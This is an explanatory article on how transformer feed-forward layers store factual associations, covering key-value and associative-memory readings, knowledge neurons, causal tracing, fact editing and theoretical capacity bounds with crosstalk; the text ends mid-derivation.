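# How many facts transformer feed-forward layers store, and why editing one fact disturbs others

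## What a stored fact is and what a feed-forward layer computes

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The prompt does not contain that word, so the information has to come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most of a transformer's weights are in components called feed-forward layers. Much of the research on factual memory suggests that these layers are the main store of facts, though not the only one. Many researchers have studied how many facts such a layer can hold and why changing one fact after training tends to disturb others.

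### From prompt to answer

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "The capital of France is" is about five tokens. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The length of that list is the model width, d. Muse Glimmer, a mid-sized model with public weights that Meta released in October 2026, has a vocabulary of 202,048 tokens and a width of 6,656, according to its developers' report, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), so its embedding table alone holds about 1.34 billion weights.

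From here on the model carries one vector per token position through a stack of blocks, 52 of them in Muse Glimmer. Each block has an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Neither overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there, which *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) writes for a whole block as

h_l = h_(l−1) + f_l(h_(l−1)),

where h_l is the running vector after block l and f_l is everything the block computes. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

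Attention moves information between positions, but each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones. The vector at "France" can take in "The capital of" but nothing from "is", while the vector at "is" can take in the whole prompt. The feed-forward layer processes each position separately, using the same weights. After the last block, the model rescales the vector at "is" and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row per vocabulary token, which gives 202,048 scores. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

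How "Paris" gets into that last vector is less settled. According to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023), early feed-forward layers add many attributes of the country to the vector at the subject, here "France". The relation reaches the last position, and attention then extracts the attribute that fits. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) found a different order in GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer model, where attention carried "France" itself to the last position and a late feed-forward layer pushed the vector there towards "Paris". One attention head could also map countries to capitals by itself, so attention stores some of the facts too.

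The timing is clearer. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) replaced the running vector at the last position in four open models, layer by layer, with the vector from another prompt. A vector from a prompt about the *language* of France began to change the answer to "French" between about 20% and just under 50% of the depth. A vector from a prompt about the capital of *Japan* produced "Tokyo" reliably only later, from about 60% of the depth in two of the models and almost 90% in another. Yet swapping the vector at the country's position worked 90 to 100% of the time in early layers. The country's identity was therefore available from the start but had not yet reached the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

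A transformer uses several layers to produce a fact such as "France, capital, Paris", rather than reading one entry from one layer. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looked for the smallest sets of layers that still produce a given fact. It found that these sets often skip layers, and that no single layer or range of layers is responsible for a fact. Most theory about capacity still studies one feed-forward layer at a time, because that case can be analysed.

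### The feed-forward layer

The standard layer takes a vector x of length d and returns another of the same length:

FFN(x) = W_out σ(W_in x).

W_in is a matrix with m rows and d columns, where m is the hidden width. Each row belongs to one hidden neuron, and its dot product with x is large when x points in the row's direction. σ then acts on each of the m numbers separately to give each neuron's activation. ReLU, a common choice in early models, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without σ, the two matrices could be replaced by a single matrix. W_out has d rows and m columns, one column for each neuron. The layer multiplies each column by its neuron's activation and adds up the results.

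*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) describes an idealised case in which this retrieves a fact. The first matrix combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into one active neuron, σ suppresses weak false activations, and that neuron's column in the second matrix adds the direction for "plays basketball". In real layers, most neurons respond to several unrelated things, but the arithmetic is the same when the pattern is spread over many neurons.

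Most current models use a gated version, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed:

FFN(x) = W_out((W_up x) ⊙ σ(W_gate x)).

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each hidden neuron now computes two numbers from x, passes one of them through σ and multiplies the two. With a smooth relative of ReLU as σ, the layer is called SwiGLU. It is the most widely adopted variant, according to *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up these layers. In Shazeer's tests, SwiGLU predicted text slightly better than a standard layer of equal size, but Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement.

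The standard layer has 2md weights, leaving aside small bias terms, and the gated layer has 3md. To compare them fairly at width 768, Shazeer cut the hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048, which leaves 4.7 million weights either way. Muse Glimmer has a hidden width of 19,968, so each of its feed-forward layers holds

3 × 6,656 × 19,968 ≈ 399 million weights.

The feed-forward layers in Muse Glimmer's 52 blocks have 20.7 billion parameters, out of 25.16 billion in all the blocks. Beckmann puts attention at roughly half the size of the feed-forward layers in a typical transformer, but in Muse Glimmer it is closer to a fifth.

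### When a layer stores a fact

In most of this work, a fact is a triple of a subject, a relation and one correct object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, treat it as a function that takes the subject and relation and returns the object. They leave out relations with several correct objects, such as (France, city), where Paris and Toulouse are both correct. The triple is a simplification, because facts in ordinary prose often involve more than two things or a relation that has no short name.

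To test for storage, researchers give each subject-relation pair a key, the vector k that enters the layer when the model processes a prompt for that fact. Each candidate object j has a vector v_j. The score of object j is the dot product v_j · g(k), where g(k) is the layer's output for k. This score is large when the two vectors point the same way. The layer stores the fact if the correct object scores higher than every other candidate, and it stores a set of facts if it stores each fact in the set.

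The test requires only that Paris rank first. The output does not have to equal the vector for Paris or even be especially close to it. This matches how a model picks its highest-scoring token, and it lets a layer store many more facts than it could if it had to reproduce each vector exactly.

The margin is the correct object's score minus the score of its strongest competitor. Suppose the correct object, Paris, scores 9, Lyon 6 and Berlin 4. The margin is 3, and if these are the model's final scores, softmax makes Paris e³, or about 20, times as likely as Lyon. A change to the weights that lowers Paris by 2 and raises Lyon by 1.5 puts Lyon ahead by 0.5, so by this test the layer no longer stores the fact, even though the change was not meant to affect it. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, define the margin of a set of facts as the smallest margin over all its facts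 and competitors, so a layer stores the whole set exactly when that margin is above zero. They found that a margin barely above zero was too small inside a transformer, where the key that the feed-forward layer receives from attention is slightly wrong. Accuracy lagged until the margin was large enough to tolerate that error.

Facts also differ in how much information they carry, which is measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one object among 1,024 equally likely candidates takes 10 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 1,024, because each question halves the number of candidates and the tenth leaves only one. A birth month takes about 3.6 bits, and an arbitrary token from Muse Glimmer's vocabulary about 17.6. When some candidates are likelier than others, the average number of bits is lower because part of the answer is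 predictable. A thousand unrelated facts of 10 bits each take 10,000 bits. Dividing the stored bits by the number of weights gives bits per parameter, the usual measure for comparing models.

### Storing a fact and being able to use it

A model can pass a storage test for a fact and still fail to answer questions about it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested encoding and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To test encoding, they gave the model the original article text up to just before the object, and either let it continue or asked for the object directly. To test recall, they asked four questions without that text, two differently worded ones for the object and two for the subject.

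GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34% of them directly. Letting the models reason before answering cut the failures to 11 or 12%. Some of the gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on either of the two encoding tasks, but counted as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions. But Gemini 3 Pro's gap was also wider for obscure facts. It recalled 85% of the encoded facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 63% of those from obscure ones.

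Plain rewording made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, but the direction of the question did. GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts when asked for the object and 74% when asked for the subject. In the key-value picture, "Paris is the capital of which country?" gives the layer a different key from the forward question and requires a different value, so storing the forward fact does not guarantee the backward one. Backward questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so Calderon and colleagues concluded that the models store the association but have trouble producing it.

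A model can know individual facts and still fail to combine them. To name the river that runs through the capital of France, it has to find Paris and then use it to look up the Seine. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three large open models on such chains with their written-out reasoning switched off. From memory, the models correctly answered 37 to 64% of the two-step questions and at most 12% once a chain had four steps, although they knew every fact involved. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names, they got at least 94% right on chains of up to three steps. One possible reason, suggested by the late arrival of the answer in Agarwal's experiments, is that few layers remain for a second lookup after the first, but those experiments did not include two-step questions.

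### Fitting more directions than dimensions

A space with d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another. Models represent far more than d things, and the usual explanation, called superposition, is that they use directions that overlap a little.

The smallest interesting case is three directions in a plane. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, note that the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare items is an equilateral triangle, with arrows 120 degrees apart:

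a = (1, 0), b = (−½, √3/2), c = (−½, −√3/2).

We read each item by taking the dot product of the current vector with that item's arrow. If only a is present, the readings are 1 for a and −½ for each of the others. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which recovers a exactly. If a and b are both present, the vector is their sum and the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so ReLU leaves both items at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. So two dimensions can hold three items if the items rarely occur together.

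Small trained networks behave this way. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five items into two numbers and then recover them. When the items were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Larger widths have room for many more items, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the width. Two random directions in Muse Glimmer's 6,656 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.012, on a scale where identical directions overlap by 1.

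Weights can overlap, as activations can, because one matrix can store the sum of many key-value pairs. When the matrix receives one key, the part of its output that comes from the other pairs is called crosstalk. As more facts share a layer, crosstalk reduces each fact's margin further, and changing the weights for one fact also affects others whose keys overlap with its key. Researchers therefore study the number of stored facts and the side effects of edits together, although this alone does not show that an edit disturbs other facts more in a fuller layer.

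## How a feed-forward layer can act as a memory, and the evidence that it does

If a_i is the activation of neuron i and w_i is that neuron's column in W_out, the output of a feed-forward layer is the sum

FFN(x) = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + … + a_m w_m.

Researchers have interpreted this sum as a memory in two ways. In the slot reading, each neuron is a separate slot. Its row in W_in detects a pattern in the input, and its column in W_out holds what the layer adds when that pattern occurs. In the associative reading, the whole list of activations identifies a fact, while a single neuron means little by itself, and W_out holds many facts added together.

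The layer's arithmetic is the same whether facts are stored in slots or spread over the whole matrix, but the effects of editing a fact should differ. With slots, someone who wants to change the capital that the model gives for France needs to find the few neurons responsible, and the edit should leave most other facts unchanged. If each fact is spread over the whole matrix, no small group of neurons holds it, and the edit can alter many other facts.

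### Neurons as slots

The idea of treating a feed-forward layer as a set of memory slots comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They noticed that the layer's formula nearly matches that of a neural memory, an older design that compares the input with each slot and uses softmax to turn the matches into weights. A feed-forward layer does the same without the softmax. They call a neuron's row in W_in a key and its column in W_out a value, so in their usage a key belongs to a neuron rather than to a fact.

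To see what the slots hold, they took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer, and sampled ten neurons per layer. For each of the 160 neurons, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. A neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 10 to statements that one thing is part of another, and one in layer 16 to descriptions of television shows. Most patterns in the lower nine layers involved wording, while patterns of meaning were more common in the upper layers.

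These are patterns in text, though, not facts. The evidence about what the neurons output is also weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each neuron's column by the output matrix to find its top-scoring token, then checked whether that token followed the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. It almost never did in layers 1 to 10. The rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. The neurons also acted in combination. A typical input activated between 10 and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-scoring token was not the top-scoring token of any single neuron in it.

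Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts directly. They used BERT, an early model that fills in blanks in a sentence, in a version with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored each neuron by

Attr(i) = a_i ∫₀¹ P′(α a_i) dα,

where P is the probability of the correct answer as a function of that neuron's activation and P′ is its slope. By elementary calculus the score equals P(a_i) − P(0), the probability lost when that one neuron is switched off. They then kept only neurons that scored high across most of the different wordings of the same fact, to remove those that respond to grammar or to particular words.

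Over 27,738 facts, this left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. That number partly reflects the method, because they adjusted the cut-off until the average fell between 2 and 5. Changing the neurons' activations is more informative. Switching off a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Switching off neurons chosen only for high activation lowered it by just 1.5%. The knowledge neurons therefore do contribute to recalling the fact, but about 70% of the original probability remains without them and must come from the rest of the network.

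Different facts can also share neurons. Pairs of facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared an average of 1.23 of their roughly four neurons, while pairs with different relations shared 0.09. Some "knowledge neurons" for Ireland's capital therefore seem to be neurons for capitals in general.

Newer work has partly restored the neuron as a unit of analysis. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. These separately trained networks rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons give descriptions as sparse as these directions do. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had reached the conclusion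 in its title a few months earlier. These results make neurons a reasonable place to look for the parts of a computation, but they don't mean that each fact has its own neuron.

### The output matrix as an associative memory

The associative reading rests on a design that Kohonen and Anderson each described in 1972. To store a value v under a key k, we form their outer product v kᵀ, a matrix whose entry in row r and column c is the r-th number of v times the c-th number of k. To store many pairs, we add the matrices:

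W = v_1 k_1ᵀ + v_2 k_2ᵀ + …

To read the memory, we multiply W by a key q:

W q = v_1 (k_1 · q) + v_2 (k_2 · q) + …

Every stored value comes back, weighted by how similar its key is to q.

Two facts are enough to see this work. Let (France, capital) have the key k_1 = (1, 0) and (Japan, capital) the key k_2 = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6 because both questions are about capitals. Let Paris be the value (1, 0) and Tokyo the value (0, 1). The outer product for France has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the one for Japan has the rows (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their sum W has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Reading with the key for France gives

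W k_1 = (1, 0.6).

Paris scores 1 and Tokyo 0.6, so the memory returns the right answer with a margin of 0.4. Tokyo's score is crosstalk from Japan and would have been zero if the keys had been at right angles.

We can remove the crosstalk by choosing the W that comes closest to returning every value exactly, instead of adding up outer products. For these two facts, the rows of W are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), and it returns exactly (1, 0) for France and (0, 1) for Japan.

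This works only if the keys have enough dimensions. Suppose we add (Japan, largest city, Tokyo) with the key k_3 = (0.6, −0.8). Then k_2 + k_3 = 1.2 k_1, so any matrix that scores Tokyo highest for both questions about Japan must also score it highest for the capital of France. A matrix with two columns therefore cannot store all three facts.

The first half of the feed-forward layer can avoid this problem by turning the short input into a longer list of activations. For example, one ReLU neuron could respond to the first number of the input, another to the second number, and a third to the second number with its sign reversed.

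| Question | Input | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, capital | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | Paris |
| Japan, capital | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | Tokyo |
| Japan, largest city | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | Tokyo |

The three lists of activations are no longer combinations of one another. If the first neuron's column in W_out is (1, 0) and the other two columns are both (−0.75, 1.25), the layer returns all three values exactly.

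The example also shows how treating neurons as slots can mislead. The first neuron looks like a "Paris neuron" because its column holds Paris, but it is active for all three questions. For the questions about Japan, another neuron cancels the Paris it adds. If we replace Paris in that column with Lyon, a value at right angles to the other two, the answer for France changes as intended. But Lyon's score also rises from 0 to 0.6 for both questions about Japan, and their margins fall from 1 to 0.4.

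Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied this reading to language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and distinguished it from the per-neuron view. In their version, the memory is W_out, and the key is the full list of m activations at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over several texts that end with that name. The value is the vector that the layer adds at that position. The key therefore identifies a subject, such as the Space Needle, but not a relation.

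### A theorem that covers every feed-forward layer

So far the associative reading is a hypothesis about how a layer might work. Garcia and colleagues, whose work on margins came up earlier, proved that it can always be made to fit. Write φ(x) for the list of activations that the layer computes from x, so that FFN(x) = W_out φ(x). This covers gated layers too, with φ(x) = (W_up x) ⊙ σ(W_gate x). Take any F inputs x_1, …, x_F, and let y_i be the layer's output for x_i. Then form the m-by-m matrix

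Σ = (1/F) [φ(x_1) φ(x_1)ᵀ + … + φ(x_F) φ(x_F)ᵀ],

which records how strongly each pair of neurons is active together. If Σ has an inverse, then for every input z, stored or not,

FFN(z) = (1/F) [y_1 K(x_1, z) + … + y_F K(x_F, z)], where K(x, z) = φ(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(z).

The function K, called a kernel, measures how similar two inputs are. The factor Σ⁻¹ "whitens" the activations, which means it gives less weight to combinations of neurons that are active for many of the inputs, much as the better matrix in the example removed what France and Japan had in common. Garcia and colleagues call the result a Hebbian memory, after the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that learning strengthens connections between units that are active together.

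The proof starts from y_i = W_out φ(x_i), which implies that the sum of the outer products y_i φ(x_i)ᵀ, divided by F, equals W_out Σ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ then gives W_out.

The short proof is also a reason to interpret the theorem cautiously. The values y_i are whatever the layer outputs, right or wrong, so the theorem also holds for an untrained layer with random weights. It holds for any set of inputs whose activations span all m dimensions, including nonsense strings. A layer therefore has many such descriptions, and we cannot use the theorem to identify which one lists the facts the layer learned in training.

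For Σ to have an inverse, the number of inputs F must be at least the number of neurons m, which is 19,968 for a layer of Muse Glimmer. When we query the memory with one of its stored inputs, the weight on that input's own output averages m/F. With exactly m inputs, the weight is 1 and the other outputs contribute nothing, as in the three-neuron example. With ten times as many inputs as neurons, the average weight is 0.1, and the rest of each answer is crosstalk from the other stored outputs. The memory still reproduces the layer's answers exactly, but it no longer works as a set of separate entries.

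When gradient descent adjusts a weight matrix, each training example adds the outer product of a correction signal and the input that the matrix received at that step. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this to write any linear layer trained by gradient descent as a key-value memory over its training data. These key-value pairs are not arbitrary, because they record what changed the weights. But the values are corrections rather than objects such as Paris, and a single fact may be spread over thousands of them.

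Garcia and colleagues also built feed-forward layers that store facts and put them into small transformers. They trained a one-layer transformer around one of these layers, which they kept fixed, then replaced it with a layer that stored a different set of facts. Without further training, the transformer answered according to the new set, so in this case the facts were clearly in the feed-forward layer. For this to work, they had to remove the connection that carries the running vector past the attention layer and freeze two of attention's weight matrices, partly to stop attention from memorising the facts itself. Ordinary language models don't have these restrictions. Garcia, Liu and colleagues list how pretrained models store facts as an open question in a companion article, *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*.

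### Tracing a fact through a trained model

To find where a trained model stores its facts, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and they save all the internal vectors. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which hides the subject and makes the correct answer, "Seattle", unlikely. The third run repeats the noisy one, but they restore one saved vector at a chosen layer and position. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carried information that the answer depends on.

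They averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the running vector at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring only the feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs. At the last token of the prompt, attention had a larger effect than the feed-forward layers.

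Meng and colleagues also tested whether the feed-forward layers merely pass the information along. They restored the running vector at a low layer but held the feed-forward outputs above it at their noisy values. Restoring the vector then no longer affected the answer. Holding attention at its noisy values caused no comparable change. Restoring the subject's vector in the low layers therefore helps only if the middle feed-forward layers can process it, as we would expect if those layers look up the subject's properties.

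In many of these prompts the relation comes after the subject. Attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, so the vector at "Needle" cannot depend on the words "is in downtown". The feed-forward layers at that position have to retrieve properties of the Space Needle before there is any information about which one is needed. In that case the layer stores a link from the subject to several properties, rather than the triple (Space Needle, city, Seattle) as one entry, and a later step has to select the city.

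*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023), which described this sequence of enrichment and extraction, also measured both steps. It used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights. To see what the vector at the last subject token contains, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the output matrix and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the later layers, close to half of the 50 tokens were words associated with the subject in Wikipedia passages. For the average of the subject's token embeddings, the rate was only 4% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of this information enters the vector after the embedding.

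Setting the feed-forward outputs to zero in ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 XL cut this rate by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. The 88% figure probably overstates how much these layers store, because removing these outputs also gives every later layer inputs unlike those it received in training.

For the extraction step, the experiment checked whether any single layer's update at the last position had the final answer as its top token. Some attention layer's update did for 68.2% of the prompts, and some feed-forward layer's did for 31.3%. Before extraction, the correct word ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was not just copying the top-ranked word. In 30% of the extraction cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the link from subject to answer could also be read from the weights of a single attention head. Attention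 therefore holds part of the memory, even in the models that supplied the evidence for feed-forward memory.

These experiments also leave open whether the feed-forward layers store a subject's properties or select and amplify properties that the subject's embedding already carries in a less readable form.

### An attempt to read the memory neuron by neuron

In *Fact Finding*, published in December 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work out how early feed-forward layers might look up a subject's properties. They studied how a small open model, Pythia 2.8B, recalls which of three sports each of about 1,500 athletes plays. For athletes whose names are two tokens long, they reduced the lookup to five consecutive feed-forward layers. The input to these layers is the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname, and the output is the sport. This reduced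 model was right 86% of the time on a filtered set of names.

The layers need something like a logical AND, which is active only when both the first and last names are present. If they only added up evidence from each name, the facts that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan played basketball could lead the model to predict that a Michael Duncan did too. A single ReLU neuron can compute an AND. If each name contributes 1 and the neuron subtracts 1, the result is above zero only when both names are present.

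The simplest hypothesis was therefore that many neurons each compute an AND for some set of athletes and directly write all the facts the model stores about those athletes. The team tested three predictions of this hypothesis, and all three failed.

If each neuron worked directly from the names, the five layers would not need one another's output. But cutting the connections between them clearly damaged the answers. The same neurons should also have mattered for every fact about one person. The team tested nine facts about Michael Jordan by disabling one neuron at a time, and found almost no correlation between the neurons that mattered for one fact and those that mattered for another. The only moderate correlation was between two years, those of his NBA draft and an Olympic appearance. Finally, the neurons that feed the answer should have computed the AND themselves. To measure this, the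 team compared a neuron's response to the full name with its response to each half:

excess = E(both names) − E(first name only) − E(surname only) + E(neither).

The excess is zero if the neuron just adds the two names and positive if it computes an AND. For the median neuron, about 23% of the excess came from its own activation function. The rest was already in its input, so earlier layers had produced it.

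A second hypothesis was that early layers scramble each name into a vector unrelated to those of similar names, as a hash function does, and later layers look that vector up. The pure form of this hypothesis also failed. It requires early layers to hold no information about sports, but a simple classifier could read the sport from the running vector, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for made-up combinations. Still, the layers did 60 to 70% of what complete scrambling would require, and Google DeepMind's team thought a mixed version was plausible, though very hard to disprove.

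One neuron looked much like a slot. It was more active for a random baseball player than for a random other athlete 89% of the time, and disabling it raised the model's prediction error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But on Wikipedia text it also responded to the word "External" in the heading "External links". The team concluded that it had mostly failed at its main goal, because it had found which layers perform the lookup and what they output, but not a set of steps that a person could follow.

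We would expect this result if facts are spread over many neurons in several layers, and it is evidence against the simplest slot reading. It is weaker evidence for the associative reading, because failing to find structure does not show that the layers add up outer products.

### Does the traced location tell us where to edit?

Meng and colleagues tested their account by editing W_out in a single middle layer of GPT-2 XL, using a method called ROME. In a test with 10,000 statements, the edited model gave the intended new answer 99.8% of the time. This result does not by itself confirm that the facts were in that layer.

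Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found little relation between the layers where tracing locates a fact and the layers where editing it works best. They took 652 facts that GPT-J answers correctly, traced each one, and edited each one separately at nine layers. They measured success as the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. If editing works by overwriting a fact where the model stores it, edits should succeed best at the layers where tracing finds that fact. But at layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, the correlation between edit success and the tracing effect was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

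The choice of edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success. Adding the tracing result for that fact and layer raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that editing methods normally change.

Much of the 94.7% may reflect a drop at the last layer, because edits achieved more than 96% of the possible increase at every other tested layer, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other measures of success, a second dataset, GPT-2 XL and three more editing methods. They also tried tasks that should depend more directly on the stored fact, such as erasing or strengthening it. Across all these tasks and methods, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage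 points. It helped most clearly on an artificial task that copied the tracing set-up by adding noise to the subject and training the model to answer anyway.

Their own explanation is that tracing finds where information about the fact appears as the model processes a prompt, while editing looks for a place where a change can control the answer. The two places can differ because each layer adds to the same running vector. For example, if layers 16 to 20 together add 9 to the score of Paris, an edit at layer 6 that adds 12 to the score of Rome can make the model answer Rome, even though the old fact is still in the weights.

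Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. Successful edits at many layers fit that conjecture, as does the later finding that different, often scattered sets of layers can produce the same fact. But if an edit works almost anywhere, its success is no evidence that the fact was there before. Tracing kept some practical use because it pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other positions. It did not identify the best layer for editing a particular fact.

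Hase and colleagues warned that their results might not carry over to models larger than GPT-J, and both GPT-J and GPT-2 XL are now old. A newer comparison suggests that even the general pattern depends on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models, testing each on 100 facts it answered correctly. In the GPT and Llama models, restoring the early feed-forward layers at the last subject token helped most, as in the older work. In the Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention layers helped more, with the effect concentrated in one layer.

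A second test by Choe and colleagues gave a conflicting result. When they kept attention in the Qwen-based models at its noisy values, the recovery barely shrank, although it should have if attention were essential. They concluded that the test had not suppressed attention strongly enough, though other parts of the model may also have compensated for the loss. They then used a stronger intervention, setting the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, and early attention again contributed more than the feed-forward layers. The four models they examined most closely have at most 1.5 billion weights, so the result is a reason to doubt that one account fits every model family, but it may not apply to the largest current models.

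All of these methods infer where a fact is stored from how the model behaves when someone disturbs it, with no known answer to check against. Checking the inference requires a model in which researchers know from the start which weights hold a fact, as in LACUNA, a test for unlearning methods.

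## How many facts a feed-forward layer can hold in theory

We can put an upper limit on the number of facts a layer can hold without knowing where or how it stores them, because a memory with few possible settings cannot represent many different sets of facts. This limit applies to every design, but how close a particular design comes to it depends on crosstalk. Most theoretical work calculates crosstalk for keys and values that point in random directions.

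### The counting bound

Suppose a layer has W weights of b bits each and must be able to store any assignment of N keys to V objects. Garcia and colleagues give a short proof of how large it has to be. Each weight has 2^b possible values, so the layer has at most 2^(bW) different settings. Each of the N keys can go with any of the V objects, which makes V^N possible assignments. A single setting stores at most one of them, because it gives one top-scoring object per key. There must therefore be at least as many settings as assignments:

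2^(bW) ≥ V^N, which means bW ≥ N log₂ V.

A square matrix with d = 1,000 has a million weights, or 16 million bits at 16 bits per weight. If there are 1,024 possible objects, each fact takes 10 bits, so the matrix can hold at most 1.6 million facts. If every fact has its own object, the number of objects V equals the number of facts N, and the limit is about 815,000. A lookup table could reach these limits by storing log₂ V bits for each key. A feed-forward layer has to compute its outputs by multiplying and adding, so it may store far fewer facts.

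The bound assumes that any object can go with any key, but a relation usually narrows the choice. Nichani and colleagues proved a version in which each fact takes log₂ D bits, where D is the number of objects its relation allows, plus a one-off amount for learning which objects those are. For example, a capital chosen from 200 cities takes about 7.6 bits, plus the one-off amount.

They also considered a memory that is too small for all its facts. Such a memory does best by storing the most frequent ones, and its average prediction error then depends on how often the others come up. If the x-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to 1/x², doubling the number of bits can at best halve the error. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti had studied the same relation between memory size and error in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (2024).

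Counting arguments set a minimum on the total number of bits needed to store the facts, not on the number of weights. Some constructions store N labels in only about √N weights, but Nichani and colleagues point out that each weight then needs about √N bits. Ignoring logarithms, a million labels would fit into 1,000 weights of 1,000 bits each. Training at ordinary precision cannot find such weights. Outer-product memories tolerate rounding much better. If every margin is at least ½, rounding each matrix entry to the nearest multiple of 1/(8d) changes any score by at most ⅛ and any margin by at most ¼. The number of bits needed per weight therefore grows only with the logarithm of d.

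### Crosstalk between random facts

Now take the outer-product memory W = v_1 k_1ᵀ + … + v_N k_Nᵀ, where all keys and values are random directions of length 1 and every fact has its own object. Two random directions overlap by about 1/√d, as *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) notes, which is about 0.03 at d = 1,000. When the memory receives key k_i, the score of object j is

v_j · W k_i = (v_j · v_1)(k_1 · k_i) + … + (v_j · v_N)(k_N · k_i).

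For the correct object, j = i, the i-th term is the signal, 1 × 1 = 1. Every other term is the product of two small overlaps, so its size is about 1/d and its sign is random. N of these terms mostly cancel, so their sum, the crosstalk, grows only as √N and has a typical size of √N/d. A wrong object has crosstalk of the same typical size but no signal. It also has two terms of size 1/√d, which we can ignore once N is much larger than d.

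With 10,000 facts at d = 1,000, the typical crosstalk is 0.1. A single wrong object would almost never reach the correct object's score of 1, but each fact has 9,999 competitors. If their scores roughly follow a bell curve, the chance that a given competitor exceeds x times the typical size is about e^(−x²/2). The largest of N scores lies near the point where this chance is 1/N, so x = √(2 ln N). For 10,000 facts, x is 4.3, which puts the strongest competitor at about 0.43 and leaves a typical fact with a margin of 0.57.

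A typical fact fails once its strongest competitor also scores 1:

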